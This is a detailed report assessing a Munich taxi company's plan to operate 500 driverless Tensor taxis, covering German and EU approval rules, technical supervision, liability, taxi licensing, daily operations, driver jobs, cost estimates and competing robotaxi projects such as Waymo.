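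### Registration

The last and most routine step is registering the cars. MTZ would apply to the registration office with the vehicle's permit, the approval of the operating area and proof of liability insurance. The office then notes in each car's registration certificate that it may drive itself only in the approved area.

Because the cars are tied to an approved area, the keeper must take them out of service at once if the approval ends. Anyone who buys a used one needs an approved area of their own before re-registering it, so MTZ could not count on selling unwanted taxis quickly.

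### Duties once the cars are running

The manufacturer still has duties after the sale. It has to train the operator's staff, report any tampering with the car's electronics, and prove to the authorities that those electronics are secure against attack for as long as the car is in use. Tensor's cybersecurity certificate could support that proof but would not satisfy the duty permanently. If Tensor went bankrupt, there might be nobody left to meet these duties, and the KBA must revoke a permit when the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements. An appeal would not keep the taxis on the road while it was pending.

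As keeper, MTZ would have to check every car each day before service. The check begins with a short test drive, then covers the brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis and sensors. Each car also needs a full inspection every 90 days and the official roadworthiness test every six months. For 500 cars, that is about 2,000 full inspections and 1,000 official tests a year. The people in charge of the work need training from the manufacturer and either a master mechanic's certificate or a technical qualification with at least three years' experience in the field.

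The keeper also has to store 13 kinds of data, including position, speed, software version and every manoeuvre that the supervisor clears. It must do so, for example, when the supervisor intervenes or after an accident or near miss. The letter of intent leaves operational data with MTZ, which could not hand some of it over entirely to Tensor anyway.

The technical supervisor can approve manoeuvres the taxi proposes, but doesn't steer the car or watch it constantly. If a delivery van blocks the lane and the taxi could pass only by crossing a solid line, the Act requires the taxi to stop, propose a way round and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. If the supervisor approves, the taxi carries out the manoeuvre. The taxi must not carry out an order that would endanger people.

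The legal term for the stop in this example is the minimal-risk condition (*risikominimaler Zustand*). The car stops in the safest place it can find and switches on its hazard lights. It must do the same if a fault affects its driving, if it reaches the limits of its abilities or the edge of its operating area, or if the supervisor or a passenger deactivates it.

In Germany, Tensor's car would also have to stop if it lost its radio connection, even though it may be able to steer and brake without a mobile network. A citywide network failure could leave the whole fleet standing in traffic with its hazard lights on.

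The supervisor must then contact the passengers immediately and find out why the car stopped before letting it continue. If a car has a defect, a person must drive it until it is repaired. If a stopped car is creating a danger, the operator must remove it at once. Anyone moving a car faster than walking pace must sit in a driver's seat inside it. MTZ would therefore need people near its cars as well as people monitoring them on screens.

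A supervisor needs a driving licence, a good record, training from the manufacturer, and a degree or technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering. But supervisors may use assistants with three years' experience in transport or the motor trade, and the manufacturer must train these assistants at least once a year. Some of MTZ's dispatchers and drivers might qualify as assistants. The Act and the ordinance do not specify how many cars one person may supervise, and that number will greatly affect costs.

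### Who pays after a crash

If one of MTZ's taxis hit a cyclist while turning right, MTZ would be liable as the car's keeper, even if nobody at the company had made a mistake. Only force majeure would release it from liability, and a software error doesn't qualify because it is part of the risk of running the car. The cyclist could claim directly from MTZ's insurer without proving why the taxi failed to brake. This liability without fault is limited to ten million euros for deaths and injuries in one accident and two million for damage to property, twice the limits for an ordinary car.

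An ordinary taxi driver would also be liable, because the law presumes the driver was at fault until the driver shows otherwise. The law makes no such presumption against a technical supervisor, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain. The cyclist would have to show that the supervisor neglected a duty, for example by approving a manoeuvre without looking at the pictures from the car. The keeper's compulsory insurance must also cover the supervisor.

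The insurer might then try to recover the money from Tensor. Under the EU's reformed product liability rules, which member states had to put into national law by 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. A manufacturer can therefore be liable for a defective driving system, as it can for defective brakes. The research service considers the division of responsibility between insurers and manufacturers the biggest open problem in this area.

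The cyclist would be well protected, but MTZ's premiums would probably rise if its insurer could not recover the money because Tensor was disputing the claim or had run out of funds. A supply contract should therefore require Tensor to carry insurance for such claims.

### EU type approval and the limit of 1,500 cars

The Act also accepts a type approval under EU Regulation 2022/1426 in place of the KBA's national permit. The manufacturer can apply to the approval authority of any member state, including the KBA, and the approval is valid throughout the EU. This route is more attractive for a company that wants to sell the same car in Denmark and Germany. The EU approval replaces only the vehicle permit, so MTZ would still need an approved operating area and a registration. The German ordinance's list of documents for these two steps does not yet include the EU approval. It mentions only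 the KBA's own permit and foreign permits that the KBA has recognised.

The regulation covers cars that carry people or goods within a defined area, as a taxi would. It also allows vehicles with a manual mode, but they may switch modes only while stationary.

The drawback is that the EU so far grants these approvals only for small series, at most 1,500 vehicles of a type per year across the whole EU. In 2022 the European Commission explained the limit by the small number of such vehicles then available, and said it would develop rules for larger series by July 2024. The limit was still in force when the research service completed its paper in late May 2026. The 2026 act could not lift the limit, because EU law sets it. In June AUMOVIO was still lobbying for approvals in large series.

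MTZ's 500 taxis would fit within the limit but use a third of a year's allowance. Tensor would have to divide the rest among its other EU customers. GreenMobility has signed a letter for up to 2,000 cars in Denmark, and that many would exceed the limit on their own if delivered in one year. Lyft and private buyers also want cars. MTZ would probably have to spread its deliveries over several years or get Tensor to promise it a share of the allowance.

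The target of 10,000 additional vehicles within 24 months is well above the EU limit of 1,500 a year, which allows 3,000 in two years. Even if the 24 months touched three calendar years and Tensor used the whole allowance in each, it could deliver only 4,500. At that rate, 10,000 cars would take almost seven years. Cars for Britain, Norway or Switzerland might not count towards the EU limit, but those countries would have to take at least 5,500 to make up the difference.

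Tensor could try to avoid the limit with national permits. The German Act and ordinance do not limit the number of cars, and they provide for a general permit for cars built in series. However, the ordinance does not change the EU's general rules on vehicle approval, so Tensor would need to clarify with the KBA how many cars it could register this way. It would also need a separate arrangement in every other country. Without a change in EU law, 10,000 cars in two years is not realistic.

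### The UN rules

A change could come through the United Nations, whose vehicle regulations the EU and many other countries apply. In 2026 its members agreed on rules for approving autonomous cars. Autohaus' *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos* sums up the standard as "at least as safe as a human" and calls its demands on the cars' driving skills modest. As written, the UN standard is slightly weaker than the German one, which requires tests to show that the car is safer than human drivers.

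New UN vehicle regulations normally take effect at least six months after the UN has notified the participating countries, so these are likely to apply from early 2027 at the soonest. The German Act can already accommodate them because it accepts comparable approvals under other rules that apply in Germany. The UN regulations could let Tensor prepare one set of evidence for many countries. They will not remove Germany's requirements for operating areas and technical supervisors, or automatically lift the EU's limit of 1,500 cars.

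### What the rules mean for private buyers

The rules make no general exception for private owners. Somebody in Munich who bought a Robocar and wanted to use it without a driver would be its keeper, and would need an approved operating area and a technical supervisor. They would also have to arrange a check every morning and a full inspection every 90 days, which few people would do just to avoid driving to work.

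A service company could take over most of these tasks. MTZ would be well placed to do this if it already had supervisors and a workshop for its own taxis, and it might be a better business than selling the cars. But the owner would still be the keeper, and the car would drive itself only in the approved area. Elsewhere, such as on a weekend trip to Italy, the owner would have to drive. Under the EU rules, the car would have to stop before handing over control at the edge of the area.

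Private demand is uncertain too. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both had KBA approval for Level 3 systems, which need neither an operating area nor a technical supervisor. In early 2026 both announced they would drop these systems because of high costs and low demand. A Level 4 car offers its owner more, but it also costs more and carries many more duties.

### Which approvals Tensor has

It is unclear which approvals Tensor holds or has applied for in Germany or elsewhere in the EU. The deal's condition about Level 4 approvals suggests that at least one was outstanding in late October 2026. The Reuters report in Claims Journal doesn't specify whether that was the vehicle permit, the operating-area approval or both. It mentions no application, though Tensor may have applied without announcing it.

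To drive on public roads in Vienna, the test car for the dispatch company there will need either ordinary vehicle approval or special permission for tests. An ordinary EU approval would remove one obstacle in Germany, because the KBA requires vehicle approval before it grants a testing permit, but it would not allow the car to drive itself.

MTZ can simply ask Tensor for the documents. An EU type-approval number begins with "e" and the issuing country's number, which is 1 for Germany. If Tensor can't yet provide either a type-approval number for the Robocar or a KBA reference for a pending application, driverless taxis in Munich are still a long way off.

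## Running and paying for driverless taxis

With a KBA permit, an approved operating area and a registration, the Robocar could drive around Munich without a driver, but it would not yet be a taxi. Taxis also come under the Passenger Transport Act (PBefG), an older law written with drivers in mind. Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg's *Personenbeförderungsgesetz (PBefG)* (2023) gives the Act as of March 2023. Parliament has amended the Act since, but Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Taxi- und Ride-Haling-Gewerbe* (2025), a paper by parliament's research service, describes the same basic rules on licences and fares.

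### What the law asks of a taxi company

A taxi company needs a licence, which lasts at most five years and lists each car by its number plate. The company has to show that its business is safe and financially sound, and that the people running it are reliable and know the trade. It must also run the service in its own name, on its own responsibility and for its own account.

This last rule suits the operator-run model. MTZ would need the authority's permission to let Tensor take over running the fleet. MTZ therefore brings to the deal a taxi licence, which Tensor doesn't have.

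The licence would require MTZ to keep the service going for as long as the licence runs, and the authority must revoke it if the company persistently fails to do so. If a software fault grounded several hundred cars for months, MTZ could lose its licence as well as the fares. It could ask the authority for a temporary release from the duty to operate, but it would have to keep the service going while it waited for a decision, perhaps by having people drive the cars using their folding steering wheels.

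A taxi company must also accept passengers who follow the conditions of carriage, if the trip is possible with the vehicles it regularly uses and nothing beyond its control prevents it. This duty to carry covers only trips within the area for which the authorities have set taxi fares.

Courts have said little about how far these duties go. Taxi Times found only one that had looked closely at the duty to operate, the higher regional court in Celle in 2017. In that case, a company had refused a 1:30 a.m. booking for a six-seat taxi because it already had other orders, and the local court sided with the customer. MTZ would find it harder to defend refusing a trip because its only free car can't drive the route, since it would have chosen cars with that limit.

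MTZ can't set its own fares either. The state government, or a body it delegates this to, sets the basic charge, the prices per kilometre and per minute, and any surcharges. For booked trips, it can also set a fixed price or allow a price range. A driverless taxi would come under the same fare rules as one with a driver, so MTZ couldn't halve its prices to attract more passengers, even if it saved a driver's entire wage.

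In return, taxis may wait at ranks and pick up people who hail them, which ride-hailing cars may not. Taxi trips within the municipality, or up to 50 kilometres beyond it, also carry 7 percent VAT, compared with 19 percent for ride-hailing trips. After VAT but before other costs, a taxi company keeps €18.69 of a €20 fare and a ride-hailing company keeps €16.81.

*Novellierung des PBefG* (2026), a May position paper from VSPV, the taxi and hire-car association of North Rhine-Westphalia, explains the economics behind these duties. Taxi companies use what they earn in busy hours to pay for being available in quiet ones, and app-based competitors concentrate on the busy hours. The association has an interest in protecting taxis from those competitors, but busy hours do subsidize quiet ones, and driverless cars would change that. A driver waiting at a rank at four in the morning costs as much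 per hour as one carrying a passenger, while a driverless taxi waiting there would cost MTZ very little extra if a supervisor were already on duty for other cars.

### Rules that assume a driver

Anyone who drives a taxi needs a special licence for carrying passengers. The research service lists the conditions, which include a minimum age of 21, two years' experience with an ordinary licence, a clean record, medical and eyesight checks, and proof of knowing the area. These conditions could not apply to a taxi without a driver. The vehicle's permit and the approved map would take their place, and the technical supervisor must meet separate requirements. MTZ's own staff would still need the special licence if they drove a Robocar with passengers in it.

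The Act also requires the taxi to carry its licence certificate during trips so that inspectors can examine it on request. The certificate may be electronic, so a display in the car or a call to the control centre might be enough, but the authority would have to agree. BOKraft, a separate federal ordinance on running passenger-transport companies, has rules on drivers' conduct on duty, what they must do when ill, and lost property. Some of these rules are pointless without a driver, but someone would still have to carry out others, such as those on lost property.

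Taxi ranks pose a practical problem as well as a legal one. Drivers move their cars up as the queue shortens, and a passenger usually opens the door of the first car and gets in. A driverless taxi would need a way to let in someone who hasn't booked, find out the destination and ensure payment. Otherwise, waiting at a rank would be of little use.

The Act lets the authority grant exceptions to its rules for up to five years to test new means of transport, if the exceptions do not harm the public interest in transport. MTZ could ask for exceptions to the rules on, for example, the certificate and serving ranks. It would still need all the approvals for the vehicle, and a business that depended on such exceptions would need a change in the law before they expired.

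A change may be possible, since VSPV expects a review of the Act's 2021 reform this year. The summary of what the association wants from the next reform lists prices fixed before the trip begins, better access to public booking platforms and stricter supervision of ride-hailing, but no rules for driverless taxis. Fixed prices would also help MTZ, since passengers might object to a running meter while a driverless car waited for a supervisor's approval.

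### Where 500 licences would come from

Munich has roughly 3,000 taxis, so 500 would equal about a sixth of the city's fleet. MTZ's last known fleet was about 90 cars. It could replace those with Robocars without new licences, because a company that exchanges a vehicle only has to present its certificate so that the authority can record the new vehicle on it. However, the authority might treat switching to driverless cars as a substantial change to the business, which would need its own licence.

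That leaves about 410 cars. According to the research service, authorities usually limit the number of taxi licences. They must refuse new ones that would threaten the local taxi trade's ability to function. They judge this by looking at demand, the number of taxis, earnings, costs and the number of company closures. After granting licences, they are also supposed to observe the market for up to a year before deciding on more.

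Even if Munich issued more licences, MTZ could not count on getting them all, because each applicant may have only one as long as there are at least as many applicants as licences. Unlike the ordinance on autonomous vehicles, the Act sets a deadline for decisions. The authority has three months, which it can extend by up to three more, and the licence counts as granted if the authority hasn't refused it by then.

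Buying other taxi companies would be legally easier. The rights under a taxi licence can pass to a new owner only with the whole business or a self-contained part of it, but the authority then doesn't consider whether the transfer would threaten the local taxi trade. However, if these companies averaged four cars each, MTZ would have to buy more than 100 of them to get 410 licences.

MTZ could also bring those companies in as partners. They would keep their licences and run the cars, while MTZ provided dispatching and technical supervision. This could well be the quickest way to a large fleet, but the letter of intent envisages MTZ operating all 500 taxis itself.

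The cars could also run on hire-car licences, which ride-hailing services use. Under the Act, these licences involve no test of harm to the taxi trade, no duty to carry passengers and usually no set fares. But hire cars can't wait at taxi ranks, their trips are taxed at the higher VAT rate, and they must return to base after each trip unless they already have another order. In a city as large as Munich, one car can't be both a taxi and a hire car. Herger shows pictures of a Robocar in Munich taxi colours at its unveiling, which suggests that MTZ has taxi licences in mind.

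MTZ would also need licences in the other cities, about 100 in each if it spread the 500 cars evenly over five cities.

### One trip from booking to payment

If someone in Schwabing, in the north of the city, phoned MTZ for a taxi to the main station, the dispatcher or dispatch software would have to check more than it does today. It would need to know whether the address, the destination and the roads between them are in the operating area, and whether a Robocar can cope with the weather. It should also check whether the passenger has heavy luggage, a wheelchair or a small child. Depending on the answers, it would send a Robocar or a car with a driver.

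A taxi driver who can't find the passenger at the address rings the bell, phones or waits on the corner. A driverless taxi would go to a stopping place chosen by its software, and the passenger would identify it by a number or a light and unlock it with a code. MTZ would need someone available by phone to help passengers who were standing on the wrong side of the road. A dispatcher could do this for less money than a technical supervisor, and most people who book by phone will expect to speak to somebody.

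Passengers would have to load their own luggage. No driver would be there to put a dropped bag back or notice an open boot, so the car would need a boot sensor and should not set off until the boot is closed. MTZ would also be responsible for damaged belongings. Under the Act, MTZ could exclude liability only for the part of a loss above €1,000, and not if it acted with intent or gross negligence.

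**Passengers who need help.** *Robotaxis* (2026), a University of St. Gallen report that also carries the branding of the driving-technology supplier Mobileye, treats help with getting in and out as an open question. A ramp can get a wheelchair into the car, but someone still has to secure it. For now, the realistic option is to send a suitable car with a driver. The licensing authority can refuse a taxi licence if the vehicle does not meet the legal accessibility requirements.

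Medical trips are similar. Drivers often take patients door to door to dialysis or hospital and have them sign a form for the health insurer. A company that replaced all of its drivers would lose much of this business.

If a passenger decides during the ride to go to a village outside the operating area, the software should reject the new destination and offer the nearest point the car can reach. The passenger could change there to a taxi with a driver, which MTZ would have to send. If the passenger had asked for the village when booking, the dispatcher would have sent a taxi with a driver from the start.

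A road closing during a trip would be harder to handle. If the car couldn't find another route, it would have to stop, and the supervisor would have to contact the passenger at once. MTZ could then send someone to drive the Robocar, or send another taxi to complete the trip.

MTZ cannot let passengers fold out the steering wheel and drive, because the Act forbids companies from renting taxis to people who drive themselves.

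Because of the duty to carry, MTZ can't blame the technology for every route it refuses. As long as it also runs taxis with drivers, an authority could argue that one of those could have made the trip. MTZ would need enough drivers on each shift to cover the trips the driverless cars can't make. It would probably need most of these drivers on snowy nights, when nearly all the Robocars might be out of service.

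Customers who book by app already pay through it. When a customer books by phone, the driver takes cash or a card at the end of the ride and writes a receipt. For phone bookings, a driverless car would need a card terminal, or the passenger would have to pay when booking. The fare ordinance can specify how passengers may pay, so MTZ should settle before launch whether it may refuse cash. MTZ also needs a rule for passengers who get out without paying, though an app with a stored card largely prevents this.

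**Lost property and cleaning.** A taxi driver can spot a phone left on the back seat and call after the passenger. In a Robocar, cameras could compare the cabin before and after the trip, but MTZ would have to tell passengers about the recording and limit how long it kept the images. If the cameras missed the phone, the next passenger or a depot cleaner would find it. A spilled drink is worse for the business, because without a driver to wipe the seat, the car must return to the depot. On a Saturday night, it would miss perhaps an hour of the week's best fares.

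**Charging.** Depot staff would have to plug in the cars unless MTZ bought chargers that connect automatically. MTZ installed four fast chargers for its first ten electric taxis. At that ratio, 500 cars would need 200 chargers. MTZ could probably manage with fewer, because the software can spread charging over the day, but it would still need a large site and a strong grid connection, both expensive in Munich.

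A driver can change a tyre, move a broken-down car out of a tram's way or explain to the police what happened. Without drivers, MTZ would need people on call across the operating area to do these things. This team would cost a lot per car at first, with ten or twenty cars, and less as the fleet grew, provided the cars stayed close together. This is another argument against starting in several cities.

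### The drivers

MTZ has not announced what would happen to its drivers. Neither the Reuters report in Claims Journal nor Herger's post quotes anyone from the company about their jobs, and VSPV's summary of its reform plans doesn't mention the subject. Herger describes a trip that German and Austrian taxi operators made to the San Francisco area in December 2025 to take test rides and meet manufacturers. They talked more about who could supply driverless taxis for Europe than about whether such taxis would come, and seem to have decided that they would rather own the cars than compete with them.

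By a rough calculation, replacing 500 driven taxis with driverless ones would reduce about 1,140 full-time jobs to about 350, not counting the drivers that MTZ kept for trips the Robocars couldn't make. The fleet would need 1,140 drivers if each taxi were on the road for 4,000 hours a year and each full-time employee worked 1,750. Without drivers, it would need about 250 people to staff 50 supervisor posts day and night, assuming one post for every ten cars. An hour of depot work per car per day would add roughly 100 more.

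If MTZ's fleet is still near 90 cars, the company has fewer than 1,140 drivers of its own. Most of the affected drivers would work for companies that MTZ bought or for competitors that lost passengers to it, and many own the one car they drive.

Some of the new jobs would also go to people other than the current drivers, because a driver without a technical qualification could become a supervisor's assistant but not a supervisor. If MTZ has a works council, the company would have to negotiate with it before replacing a large part of its staff, and would probably have to agree on compensation. The calculation below excludes this one-off compensation cost.

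A shortage of drivers would reduce the effect. *Robotaxis* predicts that driverless vehicles will be especially useful in regions where public transport can't find enough staff. If MTZ had shifts it couldn't fill, it could use Robocars for those first, without dismissing anyone. It would save less, because it wouldn't have been paying wages for those shifts, but it would gain fares it currently misses.

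### What MTZ could afford to pay

The subscription fee is not public, but it is possible to estimate the most that MTZ could pay per car and year without doing worse than with a driven taxi:

**S = L − K − T/n − C**

Here *S* is the highest affordable subscription, and *L* is the driver cost saved. *K* is the added yearly cost of the vehicle. *T* is the yearly cost of one supervisor post for all the hours the fleet operates, and *n* is the number of cars that share it. *C* is the added cost of cleaning, checks and other services.

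The formula assumes that a driverless taxi carries the same passengers at the same fares as a taxi with a driver, and so earns the same revenue. It also assumes that MTZ pays the subscription in addition to buying the car.

| Input | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| *L* | 4,000 driver hours at €20 | €80,000 |
| *K* | A €175,000 car instead of a €50,000 taxi | €30,000 |
| *T* | 8,760 supervisor hours at €35 | €307,000 |
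| *C* | Depot work, inspections, mobile data, recovery | €12,000 |

The driver's hourly cost starts from the German minimum wage, which is €13.90 in 2026 and rises to €14.60 in January 2027. The higher figure is more suitable because MTZ won't have driverless taxis before then. Social contributions of about 22 percent and another 13 percent for holidays and sick leave bring it to roughly €20. Drivers on commission may earn more than the minimum, and every extra euro per hour would raise *S* by €4,000. This assumes that two drivers share a car and together work 4,000 hours a year, or about 11 hours a day.

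Tensor and MTZ have not disclosed a price for the Robocar. *Robotaxis* cites a 2024 estimate of more than $200,000 for a robotaxi, or about €175,000 at an assumed rate of $1.15 to the euro. The estimate is two years old and does not refer to Tensor's car. The calculation writes off both the Robocar and an ordinary taxi over five years with no resale value, charges 5 percent interest on half the price difference, and adds €2,000 for insurance. Assuming no resale value is pessimistic for an ordinary taxi but reasonable for a Robocar, because its next owner would also need an approved operating area.

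MTZ can no longer count on the city to reduce that price difference. The City of Munich's *E-taxi support programme* offered up to €10,000 per electric taxi, but it closed to new applications at the end of 2025. EU rules on small subsidies also limited each company to €300,000 over three years, enough for only 30 of MTZ's possible 500 taxis at the full rate.

The calculation assumes that a supervisor earns €25 an hour, with the same additions as for a driver. Because a taxi fleet runs day and night, each supervisor post requires about five full-time employees. *C* consists of an hour of depot work per car per day at €25, plus about €3,000 a year for the extra inspections, mobile data and recovering stopped cars.

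The table gives *S* for three levels of use, rounded to the nearest thousand euros. A negative figure means MTZ would lose money even if Tensor charged nothing for the technology.

| Driver hours saved per car and year | 5 cars per post | 10 cars per post | 20 cars per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | −€53,000 | −€23,000 | −€7,000 |
| 4,000 | −€23,000 | €7,000 | €23,000 |
| 6,000 | €17,000 | €47,000 | €63,000 |

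At 4,000 hours and ten cars per post, MTZ could afford a software subscription of about €600 a month per car. That is not much for software that Tensor would have to maintain, secure and get approved again after changes. Below about eight cars per post, MTZ could not afford any subscription.

How much each taxi is used matters as much as supervision. A taxi that runs only one shift a day saves one driver's wages, but the car and the supervisor post still cost the same. At 2,500 hours, one post would have to cover almost 40 cars before MTZ could pay anything. The company should therefore use its first Robocars where it now needs two or three drivers a day for each car, and keep human drivers in its single-shift taxis.

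The equal-revenue assumption probably overstates what the Robocar would earn at first, because a small operating area, bad weather and trips to the depot would all reduce its takings. If a taxi takes €30 an hour before VAT (another assumption), losing a tenth of the revenue costs €12,000 a year, which would more than use up the €7,000. Later, a driverless car might earn more than one with a driver by working hours that no driver wants.

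Better scheduling would help MTZ most. The calculation assumes every post is staffed around the clock, although fewer taxis are out at four on a Tuesday morning than on a Friday evening. If MTZ could match its supervisors perfectly to the cars in service, it would pay for only 4,000 hours of shared supervision per car. *S* would then be €10,000 with five cars per post, €24,000 with ten and €31,000 with twenty. A fleet of several hundred cars could come close to this, but a small fleet can't, because even three cars at night need someone on duty.

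The price of the car also matters, though less than these two factors. With ten cars per post, a Robocar at €100,000 would raise the affordable subscription to about €24,000, and one at €250,000 would lower it to about minus €10,000.

If Tensor included the car in the subscription, MTZ could pay roughly €47,000 a year per car. This might suit MTZ better than buying the cars, even if it cost slightly more overall. Buying 500 cars at €175,000 each would take €87.5 million, a very large sum for a company of MTZ's size. With a subscription, Tensor would also share the loss if the cars stood idle.

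Published cost figures vary more than these results. According to *Robotaxis*, automated ride-hailing in the United States now costs about $5 to $10 per kilometre, much more than an ordinary taxi. This figure appears in a passage on affordability, so it may be closer to fares than to operators' costs. For 2035, *Robotaxis* gives a range of $0.40 to $1.10 per kilometre in Europe and the United States, based on three studies, two of them from 2025 and 2026.

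MTZ's costs would probably fall between the two. In the middle case, the car, its extra insurance, the supervision and the services cost about €84,000 a year. Over an assumed 60,000 kilometres, that is €1.40 per kilometre, or about $1.60, before electricity, repairs and the subscription. The comparison is rough because the studies may count empty kilometres differently. But even at the top of the 2035 range, MTZ could spend only about €57,000 a year per car in total, and buying the car and paying for a tenth of a supervisor post already come to €70,000. To reach that range, MTZ would need much cheaper cars, more cars per supervisor, or many more kilometres from each car.

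The Chinese company Pony.ai reports that its driverless taxis in Guangzhou and Shenzhen already earn enough to cover the cost of each vehicle. *Robotaxis* forecasts lower costs in China because staff and hardware are cheaper there. MTZ would have to pay German wages, and its hardware costs would depend on the price Tensor eventually sets.

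## How the plan compares with other driverless services in Munich

Four other projects aim to bring driverless rides to Munich, and three already have cars on the streets. Waymo is testing cars for its own service. Uber offers trial rides with Momenta and has announced a separate project with Autobrains, an Israeli company. The municipal transport company MVG and its parent, the city utility SWM, are testing three Volkswagen vans in the MINGA research project. All the cars still have a safety driver.

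| Project | Driving system | Owner of the cars | Who holds the customer | Stage in early December 2026 | Safety driver aboard | Paid driverless rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTZ and Tensor | Tensor | Undisclosed | MTZ | Letter of intent | No known tests in Munich | No date |
| Waymo | Waymo | Probably Waymo | Waymo | Mapping and tests | Yes | Towards the end of 2027 |
| Uber and Momenta | Momenta | Undisclosed | Uber | Free public rides | Yes | No date |
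| Uber and Autobrains | Autobrains | Undisclosed | Uber | Announced | No known tests in Munich | No date |
| MINGA | IAV | Probably SWM/MVG | MVG | Tests without passengers | Yes | No date |

### Who is furthest along

Waymo is the only one with a target date for paid rides. According to its Munich page, Waymo first drives its cars manually to map the streets, then lets them drive themselves with a safety driver, and finally removes the safety driver. The tests run day and night in at least 17 of the city's 25 districts. Herger wrote in October that the tests were already extensive, but it is unclear how much of the driving the software does.

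Waymo's date of the end of 2027 is a target, as the company is still working with the authorities to obtain the approvals, according to the City of Munich's *The robotaxi provider Waymo is coming to Munich*. Waymo needs the same approvals as Tensor and MTZ.

Unlike MTZ and Tensor, Uber and Momenta already carry the public. Monika (2026), in *Uber, Momenta launch Robotaxi pilot operation in Munich*, reports that their pilot began on 18 November and covers much of northern Munich, including the area around the Olympic Park. Customers who register in the Uber app may get a self-driving car when they order an UberX, Electric or Comfort ride. The partners plan to extend the pilot to other parts of the city, but Momenta's KBA approval covers only testing.

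Christoph Weigler, who runs Uber's German business, expects human drivers to work alongside autonomous cars on its platform, so MTZ's mix of driverless and driven taxis gives it no advantage over Uber.

Uber's project with Autobrains is at about the same stage as MTZ's. Müller reports in *Uber to begin testing autonomous robotaxis in Munich* that the companies have not disclosed a carmaker, a fleet size or a date for the first passengers. Autobrains divides the driving among specialised AI agents, each for certain traffic situations, and wants its software to work in cars from different manufacturers. If that succeeds, Uber could choose cheaper cars, whereas MTZ would get both the car and the software from Tensor.

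MINGA is the smallest and least commercial project. IAV, the engineering company that equipped its three VW ID. Buzz vans, describes tests on set routes in Gern, a residential neighbourhood in the west of the city. SWM/MVG have held a testing permit since mid-August 2026. In a later phase, the vans will respond to bookings and combine several passengers' trips. Selected test users may ride after that.

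The federal transport ministry is paying about 13 million euros towards MINGA, which also includes a self-driving bus and buses that follow one another in a convoy. The vans are meant to take people to and from the underground, so they would compete with taxis mainly for short trips. The project may be more useful to MTZ as a source of experience, since its 16 partners include the city's mobility department, and MVG is learning how to connect self-driving vehicles to a control centre.

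### Waymo's record as the standard

Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. It had 4,488 driverless vehicles in late November, when it recalled all of them (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). These figures work out to about 16 rides per vehicle per day. Waymo has 13 US operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

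Waymo also compares its crashes with those of human drivers. Sataua reports that over the 271.3 million driverless miles (about 437 million kilometres) to June 2026, the company counted 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than it would expect from comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or worse. In its September update, Waymo also reports 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86 percent fewer involving cyclists and 82 percent fewer involving motorcyclists.

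The method starts with the crashes that Waymo has to report to the US road safety agency. Waymo counts them regardless of fault and compares them with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The human figure needs correcting, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) lists adjustments for vehicle type, road type and underreporting. Human drivers often don't tell the police about minor crashes such as dented bumpers, while Waymo must report them. Leaving the figure uncorrected would make human drivers look too safe, but correcting it too much would make Waymo look safer than it is.

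The percentages rest on very different numbers of crashes. Waymo estimates that its cars avoided 841 injury crashes, a reduction of 82 percent. That implies about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers, which is enough for a fairly stable result. For serious injuries, its figures to March 2026 give 47 fewer crashes, a reduction of 94 percent. That implies about three crashes, compared with about 50 for human drivers. Three more would have lowered the reduction to 88 percent, so the exact percentage means little, although Waymo would still have done far better than human drivers.

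Waymo's own researchers did much of this work. In an early comparison over 7.14 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of 85 percent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper on the kinds of crashes driverless cars have, gives the reduction in the same comparison as 80 percent. This small difference suggests how much such results depend on the method. A later comparison by Kusano's team, over 56.7 million miles, found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

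Insurance data support the same conclusion. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with newer cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. These findings are useful because they don't depend on police reports, although Waymo was again involved.

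Waymo's safety record applies only partly to Munich. In the figures to March, about nine-tenths of the miles came from Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, where snow on the streets is extremely rare. According to an earlier version of the safety page, Waymo used human benchmarks for surface streets, so the results may have little bearing on motorways. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and cars keep changing, so results from earlier years may not reflect today's system.

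Motorways have since become Waymo's main problem. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. The state's regulator called the driverless freeway trips an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them on 11 November. Waymo then stopped these trips in all five areas where it offered them. Similar incidents in May had already led to a suspension, and the corrections made then were evidently not enough.

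The recalls that followed concerned robotaxis driving into closed freeway lanes (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*) and, according to Rivers, failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo has by far the longest record in the table and still has trouble with roadworks and hand signals, so the KBA has good reason to test Tensor's car thoroughly on both.

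Tensor would need years to match Waymo's safety record. Waymo's figures imply about 0.4 injury crashes per million kilometres, compared with about 2.4 for human drivers in the same American areas. By the rule of thumb for crash-free driving, Tensor would need about 1.3 million kilometres without an injury crash to show that its car was safer than those drivers. Fifty taxis driving 60,000 kilometres a year each could cover that distance in about five months. To show that the car was at least as safe as Waymo's, they would need about seven million kilometres, also without an injury crash, which would take more than two years. Even a car exactly as safe as Waymo's would probably have about three injury crashes over that distance, so showing this would take longer. These are American crash rates, and German rates may differ.

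### Running the cars, servicing them or waiting

A taxi company can wait until others have shown what works, look after driverless cars for a platform, or run them itself, as MTZ plans to.

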